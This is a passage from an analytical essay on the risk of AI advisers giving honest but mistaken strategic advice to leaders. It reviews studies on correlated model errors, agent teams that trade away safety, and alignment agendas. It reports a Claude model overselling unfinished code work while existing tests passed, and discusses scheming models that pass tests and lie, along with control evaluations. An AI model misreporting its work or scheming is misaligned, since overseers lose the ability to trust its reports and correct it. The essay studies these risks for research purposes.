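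Using models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how 15 models judged true and false statements, using both their text answers and signals inside the models. In one version of the internal test, errors had a correlation of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. At those correlations, a panel of five models is equivalent to 2.0 independent models if they come from one family and 2.5 if they come from different families. But pairs from different families accepted the same false statement 8.9 percent of the time, almost as often as pairs from one family (9.8 percent). In another version, pairs from different families did so slightly more often than pairs from one family.

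The reason is that shared errors also depend on how often each model is wrong. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept a false statement is

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

With error rates of 20 percent and r = 0.4, the chance of a shared error is 10.4 percent, compared with 4 percent for independent models. The second model would therefore miss about half of the first one's errors and expose the rest. Reducing r to 0.3 lowers the chance of a shared error to 8.8 percent, while keeping r at 0.4 and reducing both error rates to 15 percent lowers it to 7.4 percent. An office would usually gain more from better models than from more varied ones, although *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

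Taking a majority vote among models doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the votes didn't show which one. The researchers could identify the best model only because they had the correct answers. A government asking about a rival's intentions doesn't have those answers, so a vote may still be better than picking one model at random.

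All these figures come from questions with known answers, and correlations on strategic questions could be higher or lower. In either case, agreement between models is weak evidence that their advice is right. Disagreement is more useful because it shows that at least one model is wrong and which points to check.

Gorbett and colleagues propose an extra check that takes little effort: presenting a model with a claim and its opposite separately. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, and people can see this without knowing which claim is true. With a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the errors that two models shared in their text answers. It can't catch a model that is consistently wrong, as the system in the invented case probably was about the rival's plans.

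The panel formula also applies to people. If five analysts each work on a problem with the same AI agent and adopt most of its choices, their reports count as far fewer than five independent opinions. 凤凰网 reports that the Anthropic trial's researchers warn of this kind of false consensus.

Engelland suggests a panel of AI personas designed to disagree, such as a technology chief and a finance chief who read the same acquisition differently. The personas may raise questions that a single answer would leave out. But if they run on one model, they probably share its factual errors and blind spots. Engelland supports the proposal with examples but doesn't test it.

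### Chats, reviewers and a safety lead

AI agents can also check one another's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a manager and eight programmers all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 percent of cases and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could meet both.

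The teams gave up much more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for two other models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, so a small gap on one task did not predict a small gap on the other.

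A group chat for the whole team sometimes helped, but not reliably. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when they were told to look for safety problems. Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, worked better. The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with written safety requirements from the manager.

Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, noticed dangerous results less often and were less likely to fix them. In a statistical analysis, these three differences accounted for 84 percent of the sepsis gap. Each agent kept to its own task, and none took charge of the whole. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, which researchers have also found in human groups.

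The software tasks are only partly relevant to advice for leaders. An agent could test the sepsis program by running it and counting the missed cases, but nobody can test a plan for an arms race that way. The researchers also judged teams by how closely they matched a single agent, so they would have missed any flaw that the teams and the single agent shared.

A third task, writing consulting proposals, is closer to strategic advice. The ten assignments ranged from managing a factory's waste to evading sanctions. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams of agents wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but adding an independent ethics lead with authority over the team made the proposals more ethical than the single agent's. However, another AI model graded the proposals for ethics and business quality, and nobody checked whether the advice would have worked. The study is therefore good evidence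 that someone should be responsible for checking advice, but it is not evidence that this person would recognise a mistaken assessment of a rival.

### Dissent teams, first views and records

A government could apply the same idea by giving a team of people the job of arguing against an AI's recommendation. Its members could object without risking their careers, since objecting would be their job, and they might make different mistakes from the model. No experiment described here tested such a team against AI advice. The study of AI teams suggests giving the team the power to delay a decision, and the Krafton case shows that a warning without any power behind it can be ignored. The team should probably also write its own assessment before reading the AI's, or it could adopt the AI's choices as the Anthropic specialists did.

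Leaders could likewise write down their own view before they ask. 凤凰网 reports that the Anthropic researchers suggest having an agent ask for the user's position first, or present the best case for both sides. Asking first may not be enough. In the trial, participants who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option than when it agreed with them. In the aircraft experiments, everyone also answered before seeing the advice, and most resisted wrong advice, but no group saw the advice first, so we can't tell whether answering first helped. A written first view would at least let leaders see afterwards how much the AI had changed it.

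Statements of confidence influence trained users. West Point cadets changed their answer after 8.5 percent of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, compared with 4.6 percent from one described as still being tested. The matched sample of the public barely distinguished between the two. Such a label is worth heeding only if it is informative, and this one wasn't, because the advice was right or wrong at random under either description. An overconfident AI that claims to be 90 percent sure could most mislead the readers who pay the most attention to such claims.

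Bryson argues that leaders should always say where their knowledge comes from, so that others can check it. She warns that a chatbot may name a source that had nothing to do with how it produced its answer. A reader who has time can still look up the source and see whether it supports the claim. Checking sources is a good defence against invented facts, such as the false report about the Chinese ship's cargo. It would have done little for the fictional prime minister, whose nine pages cited real sources but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

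A log of prompts and answers would show an inquiry how an AI contributed to a bad decision, though it can't stop the decision when it is made. Such records are the subject of the dispute in Washington over Trump's chats with Grok. The Anthropic trial strengthens the case for keeping them, because most participants recalled their decisions accurately but left the AI agent out of their explanations. An inquiry that relied on such testimony would underestimate the AI's part. If an office also recorded the outcomes, it could eventually learn how often its adviser's confident statements came true.

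Records matter only if someone has the power to demand them and act on them. Bryson thinks there is no simple way to monitor whether leaders use AI well. She argues that the more powerful a person is, the more important it is that they work within a network that holds them to account. Her argument concerns political institutions in general, and none of the experiments tests it. Accountability also works better for reversible decisions. A court could order Krafton to reinstate the man it had fired, but a parliamentary investigation can't undo a war begun on bad advice.

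## Why do alignment research agendas rarely address this risk?

If leaders and their staffs can't reliably catch bad advice, somebody has to improve the advice before it reaches them. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, but most of its methods check whether an AI has bad goals, hides something or has dangerous skills. An AI adviser that honestly tries to help but misjudges a rival would pass most of these checks. The main exception is scalable oversight, which studies ways to help people judge AI work they couldn't judge unaided.

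### What each agenda would catch

The table compares five major agendas. Its last column is an inference from how each method works, not an experimental result.

| Agenda | Failure it targets | What it assumes | Effect on an honest but wrong strategist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training | Unhelpful or harmful answers | Graders can tell which answer is better | Rewards advice that convinces graders, right or wrong |
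| Scalable oversight | Faults that people can't find unaided | AI can help reduce a hard question to ones people can judge | Could expose a weak inference, unless the models and the judge all share it |
| Interpretability | Hidden goals, misleading explanations | Researchers can read a model's internal reasoning | Would mostly confirm that the adviser is sincere |
| Work against scheming | Deliberate deception and sabotage | Researchers can provoke, detect or block hostile acts | Would find no hostile intent |
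| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Skills that could enable severe harm | Test tasks can stand in for real harm | Looks for too much skill, when the fault is too little |

Scalable oversight, which Shah and colleagues call amplified oversight, comes closest to addressing this risk. They want feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind an AI's output and could reflect on it without limit. In one method, developers train two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. This might have protected the invented prime minister from bad advice. One copy could have pointed out that a data centre is evidence of a rival's capabilities but not of its intentions, and the judge could have understood the objection without any secret information.

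The method would fail if the second copy had learned from the same histories of arms races and was just as likely to make the inference. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions. They suggest modelling such biases and correcting for them, but researchers can measure a bias only by comparing people's answers with better ones, and they have few better answers to strategic questions. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith says that how far scalable oversight can go is an open question. He doubts, for example, that it could enable average online crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

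Interpretability researchers study the computations inside a model. Shah and colleagues hope to use this research to catch misaligned systems that pass other tests, to check whether a model's explanation matches its internal reasoning, and to give human overseers more information. The first two uses would have found no problem with the prime minister's system, which had no hidden aim and gave its real reasons. The third might have helped if it had shown that the 90 percent figure had little basis. When Shah and colleagues wrote in 2025, interpretability was not yet advanced enough for any of these uses.

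Some methods for studying scheming could be adapted to study honest errors. In a control evaluation, a red team (people who play the attacker) trains or instructs a model to cause harm, and researchers test whether the safeguards stop it. A red team could instruct a model to give officials subtly bad advice and count how often the officials notice. Officials who missed deliberate errors would probably miss honest ones too. Catching the deliberate errors would be weaker evidence that honest ones would be caught, because a second copy of the model checking the advice might recognise a planted error but make the same honest one itself.

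Dangerous-capability evaluations are the least relevant to this risk. They measure whether a model has skills that could enable severe harm, such as hacking, and developers typically use them to argue that a model is too weak to need safeguards. But a model that gives strategic advice can be dangerous because it lacks skill, and one that does badly on every hacking test could still persuade a prime minister to start a race.

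### Google DeepMind's four kinds of risk

In an April 2025 paper, Shah and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's approach to severe harm, which they define as harm that significantly damages humanity. Besides misuse, misalignment and mistakes, they name a fourth area, structural risks. These arise from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented them.

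The paper by Shah and colleagues addresses misuse and misalignment but leaves mistakes and structural risks out of scope. They exclude mistakes because they trust ordinary safety engineering to prevent them, though they concede that human mistakes rarely cause severe harm partly because the bar for severe harm is so high. They exclude structural risks because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't easily create. The paper spends about two pages on mistakes and 38 on ways to address misalignment.

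Flawed strategic advice doesn't fit neatly into any of the four areas. The paper defines a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, such as the commands that overload a power line. The prime minister's nine pages of advice did harm indirectly, through her decision and the rival's response to it. The paper's definition of structural risk also excludes this case, because a better answer from a single system could have prevented the race. Shah and colleagues say that their areas overlap and don't cover everything, but a company can easily end up with no team responsible for a risk that falls between them.

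The paper does list four remedies for mistakes: more capable AI, keeping AI away from extreme stakes, staged deployment, and "shields" that verify that an action is safe. The last two work better for controlling a power grid than for advising a government. A program can block a command that would exceed a line's rated load, but no program can verify that tripling a computing budget is safe. Staged deployment would let the AI adviser handle routine questions first, but success on those is weak evidence of how well it would advise in a crisis. More capable AI may help, but how much its judgment would improve is disputed.

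Some of the paper's misalignment work would also make advice safer. Shah and colleagues want models that keep track of their own uncertainty, so that a monitoring system can pass doubtful cases to a stronger one. They also suggest training models to check with the user before taking any important, irreversible action.

This is one company's plan, and it describes itself as exploratory. By its own account, it is similar to Anthropic's earlier description of Anthropic's approach, but puts more emphasis on robust training, monitoring and security. It says OpenAI has focused on automating alignment research. A company has more reason to worry about honest errors in its safety research when it relies more on AI to do that research.

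### A fault between alignment and capability

Alignment researchers mostly ask whether an AI is trying to do the right thing, and capability researchers make it better at what it does. An adviser that is honest but wrong is trying to do the right thing and failing. Wei Dai, an independent researcher who writes about AI risk, draws this distinction for AI systems that do alignment research. Some may not try very hard, while others may try hard and make innocent mistakes. Dai suggests that the second problem could be more serious because it is harder to see. Users notice when an AI cuts corners on easy tasks. If developers fixed that, their systems would seem well aligned but might still produce wrong solutions to hard problems that look right to both people and the systems themselves.

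Google DeepMind's paper lists more capable AI as a remedy for mistakes, which leaves part of the problem to capability researchers. They have good measures of success for much of their work, but not for this part. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argues that a company can ultimately judge capabilities by objective results such as revenue, but can judge alignment only through human opinion, which may be faulty. Capability researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. Strategic judgment is more like alignment in both respects, even if an organisation assigns it to capability researchers.

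Safety researchers have their own reason to avoid the problem. A good strategist has to reason precisely and notice when something doesn't make sense, and an AI with those skills would also be better at building more powerful AI. Researchers who think AI is already advancing too fast may not want to improve those skills.

### What customers notice

A company also has stronger reasons to fix some faults than others, as Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold unfinished work on difficult tasks. When he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a new design, it wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones. It wrote in its summary that the old versions remained for compatibility. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't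 changed.

A paying customer would soon discover such a fault, so the developer has a strong reason to fix it. Greenblatt gave a 70 percent chance that the behaviour he described would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45 percent chance that it would be virtually gone. But he thought similar faults would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work may not be much easier than doing it. Strategic advice is one of these tasks.

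Greenblatt describes four ways companies might solve their commercial problem. They could collect better training data for tasks that are easy to verify, or have AI optimise simple measures and accept weaknesses elsewhere. They could also develop oversight methods for tasks on which people mostly agree. Any of these three could produce a profitable product while doing little for the hardest questions. The fourth is to find general methods that make good performance carry over from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. Greenblatt thinks this would mostly or fully solve the problem, provided the AI isn't scheming.

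Commercial pressure could therefore improve strategic advice even if no company set out to do so. Companies can also learn from results that arrive late. If customers report a year later that the business plans they bought failed, a developer could train on thousands of those reports. But decisions about war or advanced AI are too rare to supply that much data. Customers' preferences may even make advice worse, since people in the experiments on flattery were more willing to return to a chatbot that agreed with them.

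Most of Greenblatt's evidence about current models comes from his own use of them, which he says is unusually demanding. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on that evidence. It also implies that safety researchers who work on faults customers notice may only do what the company would have done anyway, or help it sell more and move faster. Greenblatt recommends that they concentrate on cases that are very hard to check, though he isn't very confident about this.

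### Problems whose importance is hard to show

Dai has a more general explanation for the neglect. Dai calls a safety problem legible if the people who decide whether to build or release an AI can understand it and see why it matters. An AI caught copying itself to an outside server would be a legible problem. It is much harder to show that an AI lacks philosophical competence, meaning skill at reasoning about questions with no agreed method of settling them. No single incident proves it, and a sceptic can dismiss each example as a difference of opinion.

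Dai argues that alignment work inside AI companies will, almost by definition, be work on legible problems. The danger is that leaders will then treat progress on those problems as a sign that it is safe to go ahead. Solving a legible problem could even do harm, if it was the only thing holding them back. Suppose, for illustration, that releasing a new system carries a 20 percentage point risk of disaster from scheming, which leaders understand, and another 10 points from bad judgment, which they don't. Let q be the chance that they would delay the release until somebody solved scheming. If they would have released the system anyway, the solution removes 20 points of risk. If they would have waited, it raises the risk from zero to 10. The expected change, in percentage points, is

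10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20

which is an increase in risk only when q is above two thirds. That much restraint seems unlikely, since Greenblatt describes AI companies as being in a huge rush. In practice, then, work on scheming probably does reduce risk. The calculation still shows why a leader shouldn't take a solution to scheming as evidence that an AI's judgment is sound.

The extent of this neglect is hard to measure. When asked, Dai could think of few examples of researchers outside a small circle making progress on the problems Dai has tried to publicise. That is weak evidence, because anyone's list of underrated problems will include some that other people have considered and reasonably judged unimportant.

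One critic, in an online discussion with Dai, argued instead that companies follow profit and would ignore a solution even if someone gave them one. Another participant replied that the heads of AI companies don't want to lose control of AI, because they would be among the victims. This is a good answer for loss of control but a weaker one for bad advice, which may harm people in other countries without anyone ever tracing the harm to the adviser. Dai is unsure whether conflicting interests or mistakes are to blame, and thinks it may well be both.

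Dai sees some hope that future AI advisers will understand the illegible problems and explain them to leaders. An adviser would need philosophical competence to do this, so the plan depends on progress on one of the problems it is meant to solve.

### Research that does address it

Some alignment research does address this risk. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes one of the field's oldest concerns as overseeing systems smarter than their overseers, with no way of obtaining the true answer. This concern applies to AI strategists that are mistaken as well as those that are deceptive. Carlsmith separates alignment research that resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, from conceptual research, which is harder to evaluate, and he wants AI to help with both. His essay also discusses how to study an AI's behaviour and internal workings to predict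 whether good work on checkable tasks will carry over to tasks that can't be checked. The models' weak results on TASTE, the test of choosing between safety research proposals, make this concern practical.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) analyses a case that involves both honest error and scheming. Before a company lets AI agents build their successors, it needs an overall safety assessment, which estimates the chance that the next generation isn't scheming. The assessment must show a low risk and be well calibrated. Producing it involves "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. If honest AI researchers misjudged the evidence, their company could approve a scheming successor in good faith.

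The alignment roadmap for *AI 2040: Plan A* goes further and plans for a world in which poor judgment may be the main problem. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, released *AI 2040* in July 2026 and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen wrote the roadmap, which they call a very rough draft, for a less favourable case, in which a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals and has to use that lead well.

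Greenblatt and Larsen name several kinds of world that developers might face, which Greenblatt also describes in his essay. In "Slopolis", the biggest unsolved safety problem is that even highly capable AI produces good-looking but low-quality work on questions that are hard to check or that experts disagree about. The AI may not detect that its work is poor. In "Hackistan", AI cheats blatantly and often, in ways that people can usually detect afterwards but struggle to prevent. In "Schemeria", it is clear that AI systems often pursue long-term goals of their own, perhaps because developers keep catching them. In "Lurkville", the systems are scheming but nobody has caught them. "Easyland" has none of these problems. Real conditions would probably be a mixture.

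Greenblatt expected Hackistan at the start of 2025, but now thinks Slopolis is more likely around the time AI fully automates AI research. The idea appears in both the essay and the roadmap, but that doesn't make it more credible, because Greenblatt helped write both. *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a forum discussion, also lists him as one of the main scenario's six authors. But he notes that others, including the alignment researcher Jan Leike, have raised similar concerns.

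To improve AI's poor work on hard-to-check questions, the roadmap proposes building tests of conceptual reasoning and strategy for which people already have good answers. The company would train AI on some of these tests and hold others back to see whether the improvement carries over. In one such test, a model that knows only what was known in 2005 might have to propose ideas about AI strategy that hold up in retrospect. Once AI is capable enough in principle to take over safety research, the company would by default stop increasing the AI's general abilities and spend most of its lead on making the AI trustworthy and good at that research. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that training AI to reason better about hard-to-check questions is capability research and could speed up the development they want to slow.

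Even *AI 2040* does not adequately address philosophical competence in AI. In an online discussion of the plan, one of its authors agreed that such competence may be very difficult to achieve and may not arise by default, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

### Should scheming come first?

It makes sense to put scheming first because a scheming AI can make other tests misleading. It could give excellent advice during testing and bad advice when the stakes were high. The roadmap therefore treats avoiding scheming as a condition for trusting tests of an AI's behaviour, and suggests that avoiding scheming may be most of the difficulty in making deference to AI go well.

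An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an adviser is scheming, a 40 percent chance that it is honest with good judgment, and a 40 percent chance that it is honest with poor judgment. A schemer always passes a test of judgment, an honest adviser with good judgment passes 90 percent of the time, and one with poor judgment passes 30 percent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the adviser is honest and has good judgment is

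(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 53 percent

and the chance that it is scheming has risen from 20 to 29 percent. If researchers had first ruled out scheming, a pass would have raised the chance of good judgment to 75 percent. But if they had ruled out scheming and never built the test, the chance would be only 50 percent. With these numbers, either kind of work alone leaves the leader close to a coin flip, and the two together do much better.

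An honest AI is also easier to correct. Greenblatt reports that when he asked models directly whether they had completed a task, they typically admitted at once that they hadn't. A scheming AI would have a reason to lie. This advantage is smaller for an adviser that sincerely believes a wrong answer, because it isn't aware of any error to admit.

These arguments justify giving scheming priority, but they don't justify waiting until scheming is solved to work on AI's judgment. Whether an AI is scheming is itself hard to check, and companies will increasingly use AI to help answer that question. Redwood Research treats wisdom and the absence of scheming as separate requirements for safely deferring to AI. Honest error may also be the more immediate problem for leaders who consult chatbots today. Greenblatt doesn't think the faults he sees in current models come from coherent hostile goals,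 and he expects scheming to become a greater worry as AI designs change and capabilities grow.

The other defence of present priorities is that ordinary progress will fix bad judgment. A comment on *anti slop interventions*, an online post about preventing low-quality AI work, argues that an AI that produces slop is almost the same thing as an AI that doesn't work very well, and that if an AI could carry out a plan that left no humans alive, its work couldn't be that bad. This is a strong objection to any story in which a single system is very bad at reasoning yet takes over the world. It is weaker against flawed advice, because there the leader supplies the power, and the prime minister's system only had to be convincing enough for her to act.

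AI's judgment will probably improve, as the gains in forecasting and conceptual reasoning suggest, but it may not improve before leaders rely on it for decisions they can't reverse. One rough estimate in the roadmap is that if AI makes AI research x times faster, it makes safety research x^0.6 times faster, because safety work is more confused and harder to verify. If AI research were 15 times faster, safety research would be only about 5 times faster. The exponent is a guess, and strategic advice might lag by more or less than safety research does. Larsen gives an 80 percent chance that AI will be speeding up AI research by between 5 and 100 times when it first becomes capable enough to take over safety research. Near the bottom of that range, developers might still have time to notice and correct bad judgment, but near the top they could be making major decisions every few weeks with AI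 advisers whose judgment hadn't caught up.

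## What does work on AI for epistemics and wisdom propose?

Alignment researchers mostly study other problems, but since 2024 a small group of researchers and funders has tried to improve AI advice directly. Much of their work is called AI for epistemics, which means using and designing AI to help people and institutions reach true, well-considered beliefs. Others want to make AI wise, which to them mostly means that it can notice the limits of its own thinking and adjust. By late 2026 these groups had produced detailed proposals and many prototypes, but nobody had published evidence that any of the tools had improved a decision by a government or an AI company.

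### The proposals of 2024

People often put off hard questions about advanced AI, such as how rival countries could coordinate while it develops very quickly, because they expect AI to help answer them later. In a project list for Forethought in January 2024, Lukas Finnveden called this one of the best arguments for waiting, but pointed out that the help could come too late, because AI might gain the abilities that cause a problem before it can give good advice about it. He therefore wanted to make AI capable of giving good advice sooner.

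Finnveden also argued that early choices could be hard to undo. An institution may need years to earn trust, so one that leaders can rely on during the transition may have to start well before it. People also agree more easily on a method before they know whose position its results will support. A government and its opposition might both accept an AI system as a fair judge of whether new models are dangerous if neither knows what it will conclude. Once its conclusions favor one of them, the other has a reason to call it unreliable.

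One of his proposals was a non-partisan government agency that would use the best available AI to advise on policy. He modelled it on the Congressional Budget Office, which was created in the 1970s and makes the US Congress less dependent on the president's budget office. Such an agency would make a government less reliant on AI companies' advisers, and its advice would be less likely to favour whoever was in office.

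Benjamin Todd's *The most interesting startup idea I've seen recently* (2024) proposes a company that builds AI tools to help with judgment calls, such as how likely it is that a new AI system is misaligned. Leaders might have to make these calls under great time pressure if AI packed a century of technological progress into less than five years. The company could start with ordinary problems in finance to earn money and credibility, then offer political leaders a free version. They would already be using the tool for other questions when they faced a major decision about AI regulation.

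That familiarity could also do harm if the tool's good record on share prices made leaders careless about checking its advice on a rival's intentions.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the effects of advanced AI, contributed heavily to these ideas. Todd credits him with first suggesting the business, and Finnveden thanks him for many of the ideas in the January list and in a longer essay in August. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Shulman argued that having six months instead of two for certain safety tasks could make an enormous difference once AI can automate its own improvement. Because so much of the thinking comes from Shulman, the agreement between Finnveden and Todd is weaker support than if they had reached their views separately.

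### Why understanding should come before building

In the August essay for Forethought, Finnveden argues that AI's ability to understand and predict the world should advance ahead of its ability to build new technologies. New technologies can cause accidents, above all an AI takeover, or reach people who would use them to make biological weapons. He suspects that better understanding would reduce both risks, but he isn't confident. He writes that his own probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if people had well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. This estimate assumes that leaders would act on their beliefs.

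Finnveden argues that AI's ability to improve understanding can advance separately from its ability to build things, despite the possible objection that both rely on the same intelligence. He says the two call for different methods, partly because engineers usually get clearer feedback. Methods that help people judge AI work without a quick test, such as scalable oversight, should therefore improve understanding more than building. In his example, an AI trained to predict the stock market might form powerful theories about the economy, but its developer would see only predicted prices. A method for drawing out those theories would give people better advice, mostly by using abilities the AI already had.

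Similarly, he wants AI to be better at convincing people of true claims than of claims in general. One way to work towards this is an experiment proposed by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which developers train AI to manipulate people, study which techniques work, and teach people to detect them.

Better AI would achieve little if people trusted the wrong systems, and Finnveden considers this problem just as important as improving the AI. He suggests that independent evaluators report how often an AI tells different audiences contradictory things. He would also consider a law against paying a company to make its AI speak well of the payer. But he warns that a law against false statements by AI could be used to push a political agenda.

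### Improving the advice or demonstrating it

Finnveden distinguishes direct work, which improves the systems and rules leaders will rely on, from indirect work, which shows leaders what AI will soon be able to do so that they invest and prepare. A team doing indirect work might build a good forecasting test or a striking demonstration for a ministry.

Indirect work is much easier. A demonstration can succeed even if its methods won't work on later models, and even if a richer company soon overtakes the team that built it. But Finnveden is unsure whether a forecasting demonstration would change many minds, because officials may judge AI mainly by how clever it seems in general or how fast it is changing the world. He only somewhat favours the indirect approach, but thinks it is worth pursuing the projects that would achieve the most for the effort, such as making sure good forecasting tests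 always exist.

AI systems had roughly matched expert forecasters by the summer of 2026, so the demonstration he had in mind more or less exists. Nobody has shown that this led a government to change how it makes decisions.

### Work that larger models will not replace

Finnveden argues that many improvements to AI advice would be useless within a couple of years, and he recommends avoiding two kinds of project for this reason. One kind relies on methods built on human expertise. Methods that use more computing power tend to overtake these, a pattern AI researchers call the bitter lesson. The other kind works on problems that companies already have huge incentives to solve, such as making AI agents work for longer without help.

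By these standards, writing a list of steps by hand for a forecasting system is a poor use of effort. But Metaculus concluded from its autumn 2025 contest and a survey of 39 developers that such engineering makes a much larger difference when everyone uses leading models. Both can be right if the advantage is temporary. A review of Metaculus's analyses estimated that good engineering improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. If so, it helps anyone who needs a forecast this week, but within about nine months, ordinary chatbots would catch up with a team that stopped improving its system.

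Finnveden prefers projects that benefit from more computing power. In one, some AI systems would write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others would forecast the answers, and others would read the paper and score the forecasts. This could produce almost unlimited practice for short-term forecasting. There would be less data for events one to twelve months away, but researchers could still tell systems to reason in different ways and see which ways worked best.

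Forecasts more than a year ahead are the hardest, because there would be no results to train on and developers would have to rely on human feedback. Finnveden would use the medium-term forecasts to find out which kinds of argument lead to the truth. He wants the lessons to be understandable to people, such as whether arguments from analogy tend to work, so that they can judge whether a lesson still applies to longer-term forecasts.

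The eighteen-month forecast in the invented case falls into this hardest group. The plan is weakest where it applies lessons from forecasts over months to forecasts over years. In the measles study, skill at short-range forecasts didn't carry over to longer ones, and lessons from six-month forecasts might not either.

Some of the work also can't wait for better AI. To learn which kinds of AI argument help people judge political questions and which mislead them, researchers have to run experiments on people as events unfold. Researchers may be able to train a future model only on old texts and test it on later events it hasn't seen, but they can't test people this way because people already know what happened.

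### Wisdom as managing one's own thinking

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024; revised December 2025), a paper by psychologists and AI researchers, examines how people cope with problems that analysis can't solve. A choice may involve values that nobody can put on a single scale, or may change what the chooser wants. The outcomes may be impossible to list, or the situation may keep changing or be far outside anyone's experience. Finding the best answer may also take too much computing. A decision about whether to match a rival's AI programme has most of these features.

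People handle such problems with rules of thumb, stories about how events might unfold, and formal tools such as risk scores. Johnson and colleagues call these object-level strategies. Their weakness is that they conflict. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice on some occasions, and a prime minister who knows both proverbs still has to work out which one applies to a rival's data centre.

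Johnson and colleagues therefore attribute much of wisdom to metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. A wise person checks whether they have the information a strategy needs, chooses between strategies that disagree, and watches for signs that the chosen one is producing nonsense. Their example is a leading cardiologist who realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms (intellectual humility). She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history (perspective seeking), considers whether the patient is too unusual for the colleague's knowledge to apply (context adaptability), and accepts the colleague's view (epistemic deference). The other metacognitive skills they list include imagining several ways a situation could develop and balancing the interests of the people involved.

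An adviser with these habits would have served the invented prime minister better, even without secret information. It could have asked whether past arms races were a good comparison, and re-examined its reasoning when it arrived at a plan that required suspending safety tests.

Johnson and colleagues accept that current models have some metacognition. Models can sort mathematics problems by the method needed to solve them and, on easier problems, tell whether a step went in the right direction. But they often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. They also often make up plausible accounts of their own reasoning. Newer models decline to answer more often when they don't know a fact, but they are still overconfident about programming tasks.

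Ordinary training doesn't fix this because it rewards the answer and not the reasoning behind it. A model could learn to copy a wise person's decisions without learning how that person reached them. Johnson and colleagues suggest asking a model for both its strategy and its answer, and rewarding it only when both are right. Another option is to train the model first to recognise when a situation calls for humility, and then to act accordingly. If training isn't enough, developers could change the design, for example by making a system stop and reconsider whenever its confidence falls below a set level. The paper reviews research and makes proposals, but it includes no experiment showing that a wiser system gives better advice.

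### Advisers instead of agents

Chris Leong, who writes a series of posts called *Wise AI Wednesdays*, is especially interested in wise AI advisers rather than agents that act directly in the world. The appeal of advisers is that a person has to act on their mistaken advice before it does harm, and that person may know something the adviser doesn't.

In *Potentially Useful Projects in Wise AI*, Leong lists a tool that would check important decisions just before they become final and flag any that looked egregiously bad. This is a modest goal, because the tool wouldn't have to know the best choice. Leong also thinks a simple chat window is unlikely to be the best way to get advice on important decisions. He encourages people to keep journals of their attempts to use AI advice, because he thinks people in a young field learn more from many informal observations than from a few rigorous experiments.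 Journals have a serious limitation, though, because people may leave out the AI's influence on them. Most of the specialists in Anthropic's trial didn't mention that influence when they adopted the AI agent's choices, and they probably wouldn't have recorded it in a journal either.

AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* describes an entry which argued that wisdom is valuable because it prevents large strategic errors, and that AI could help by simulating unfamiliar situations. But the entry argued that AI would struggle to correct wrong paradigms, meaning mistaken basic pictures of a situation. If decision-makers wrongly believe that a rival is racing them, for example, simulations of an arms race won't reveal the mistake.

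The distinction between an adviser and an agent also matters less when the person can't check the advice, as Redwood Research's doubts about human sign-off suggest. The distinction may not last, either. Johnson and colleagues expect AI to remain a tool that people work with, at least in the medium term, but by August 2026 Claude was already leading, under supervision, about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work.

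### What people have built and funded

Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools for strategic awareness. One would make forecasts as easy to get as search results. If a user asked how good British AI will be in two years, the tool would turn this vague question into several precise ones, look up how often similar things have happened, search for recent evidence and give probabilities. It could also warn users when a question fell outside the areas where it had forecast well. Forethought considers a basic version feasible now, but notes that models often fail to recognise when a question is unfamiliar, and that some of the most important questions are unfamiliar.

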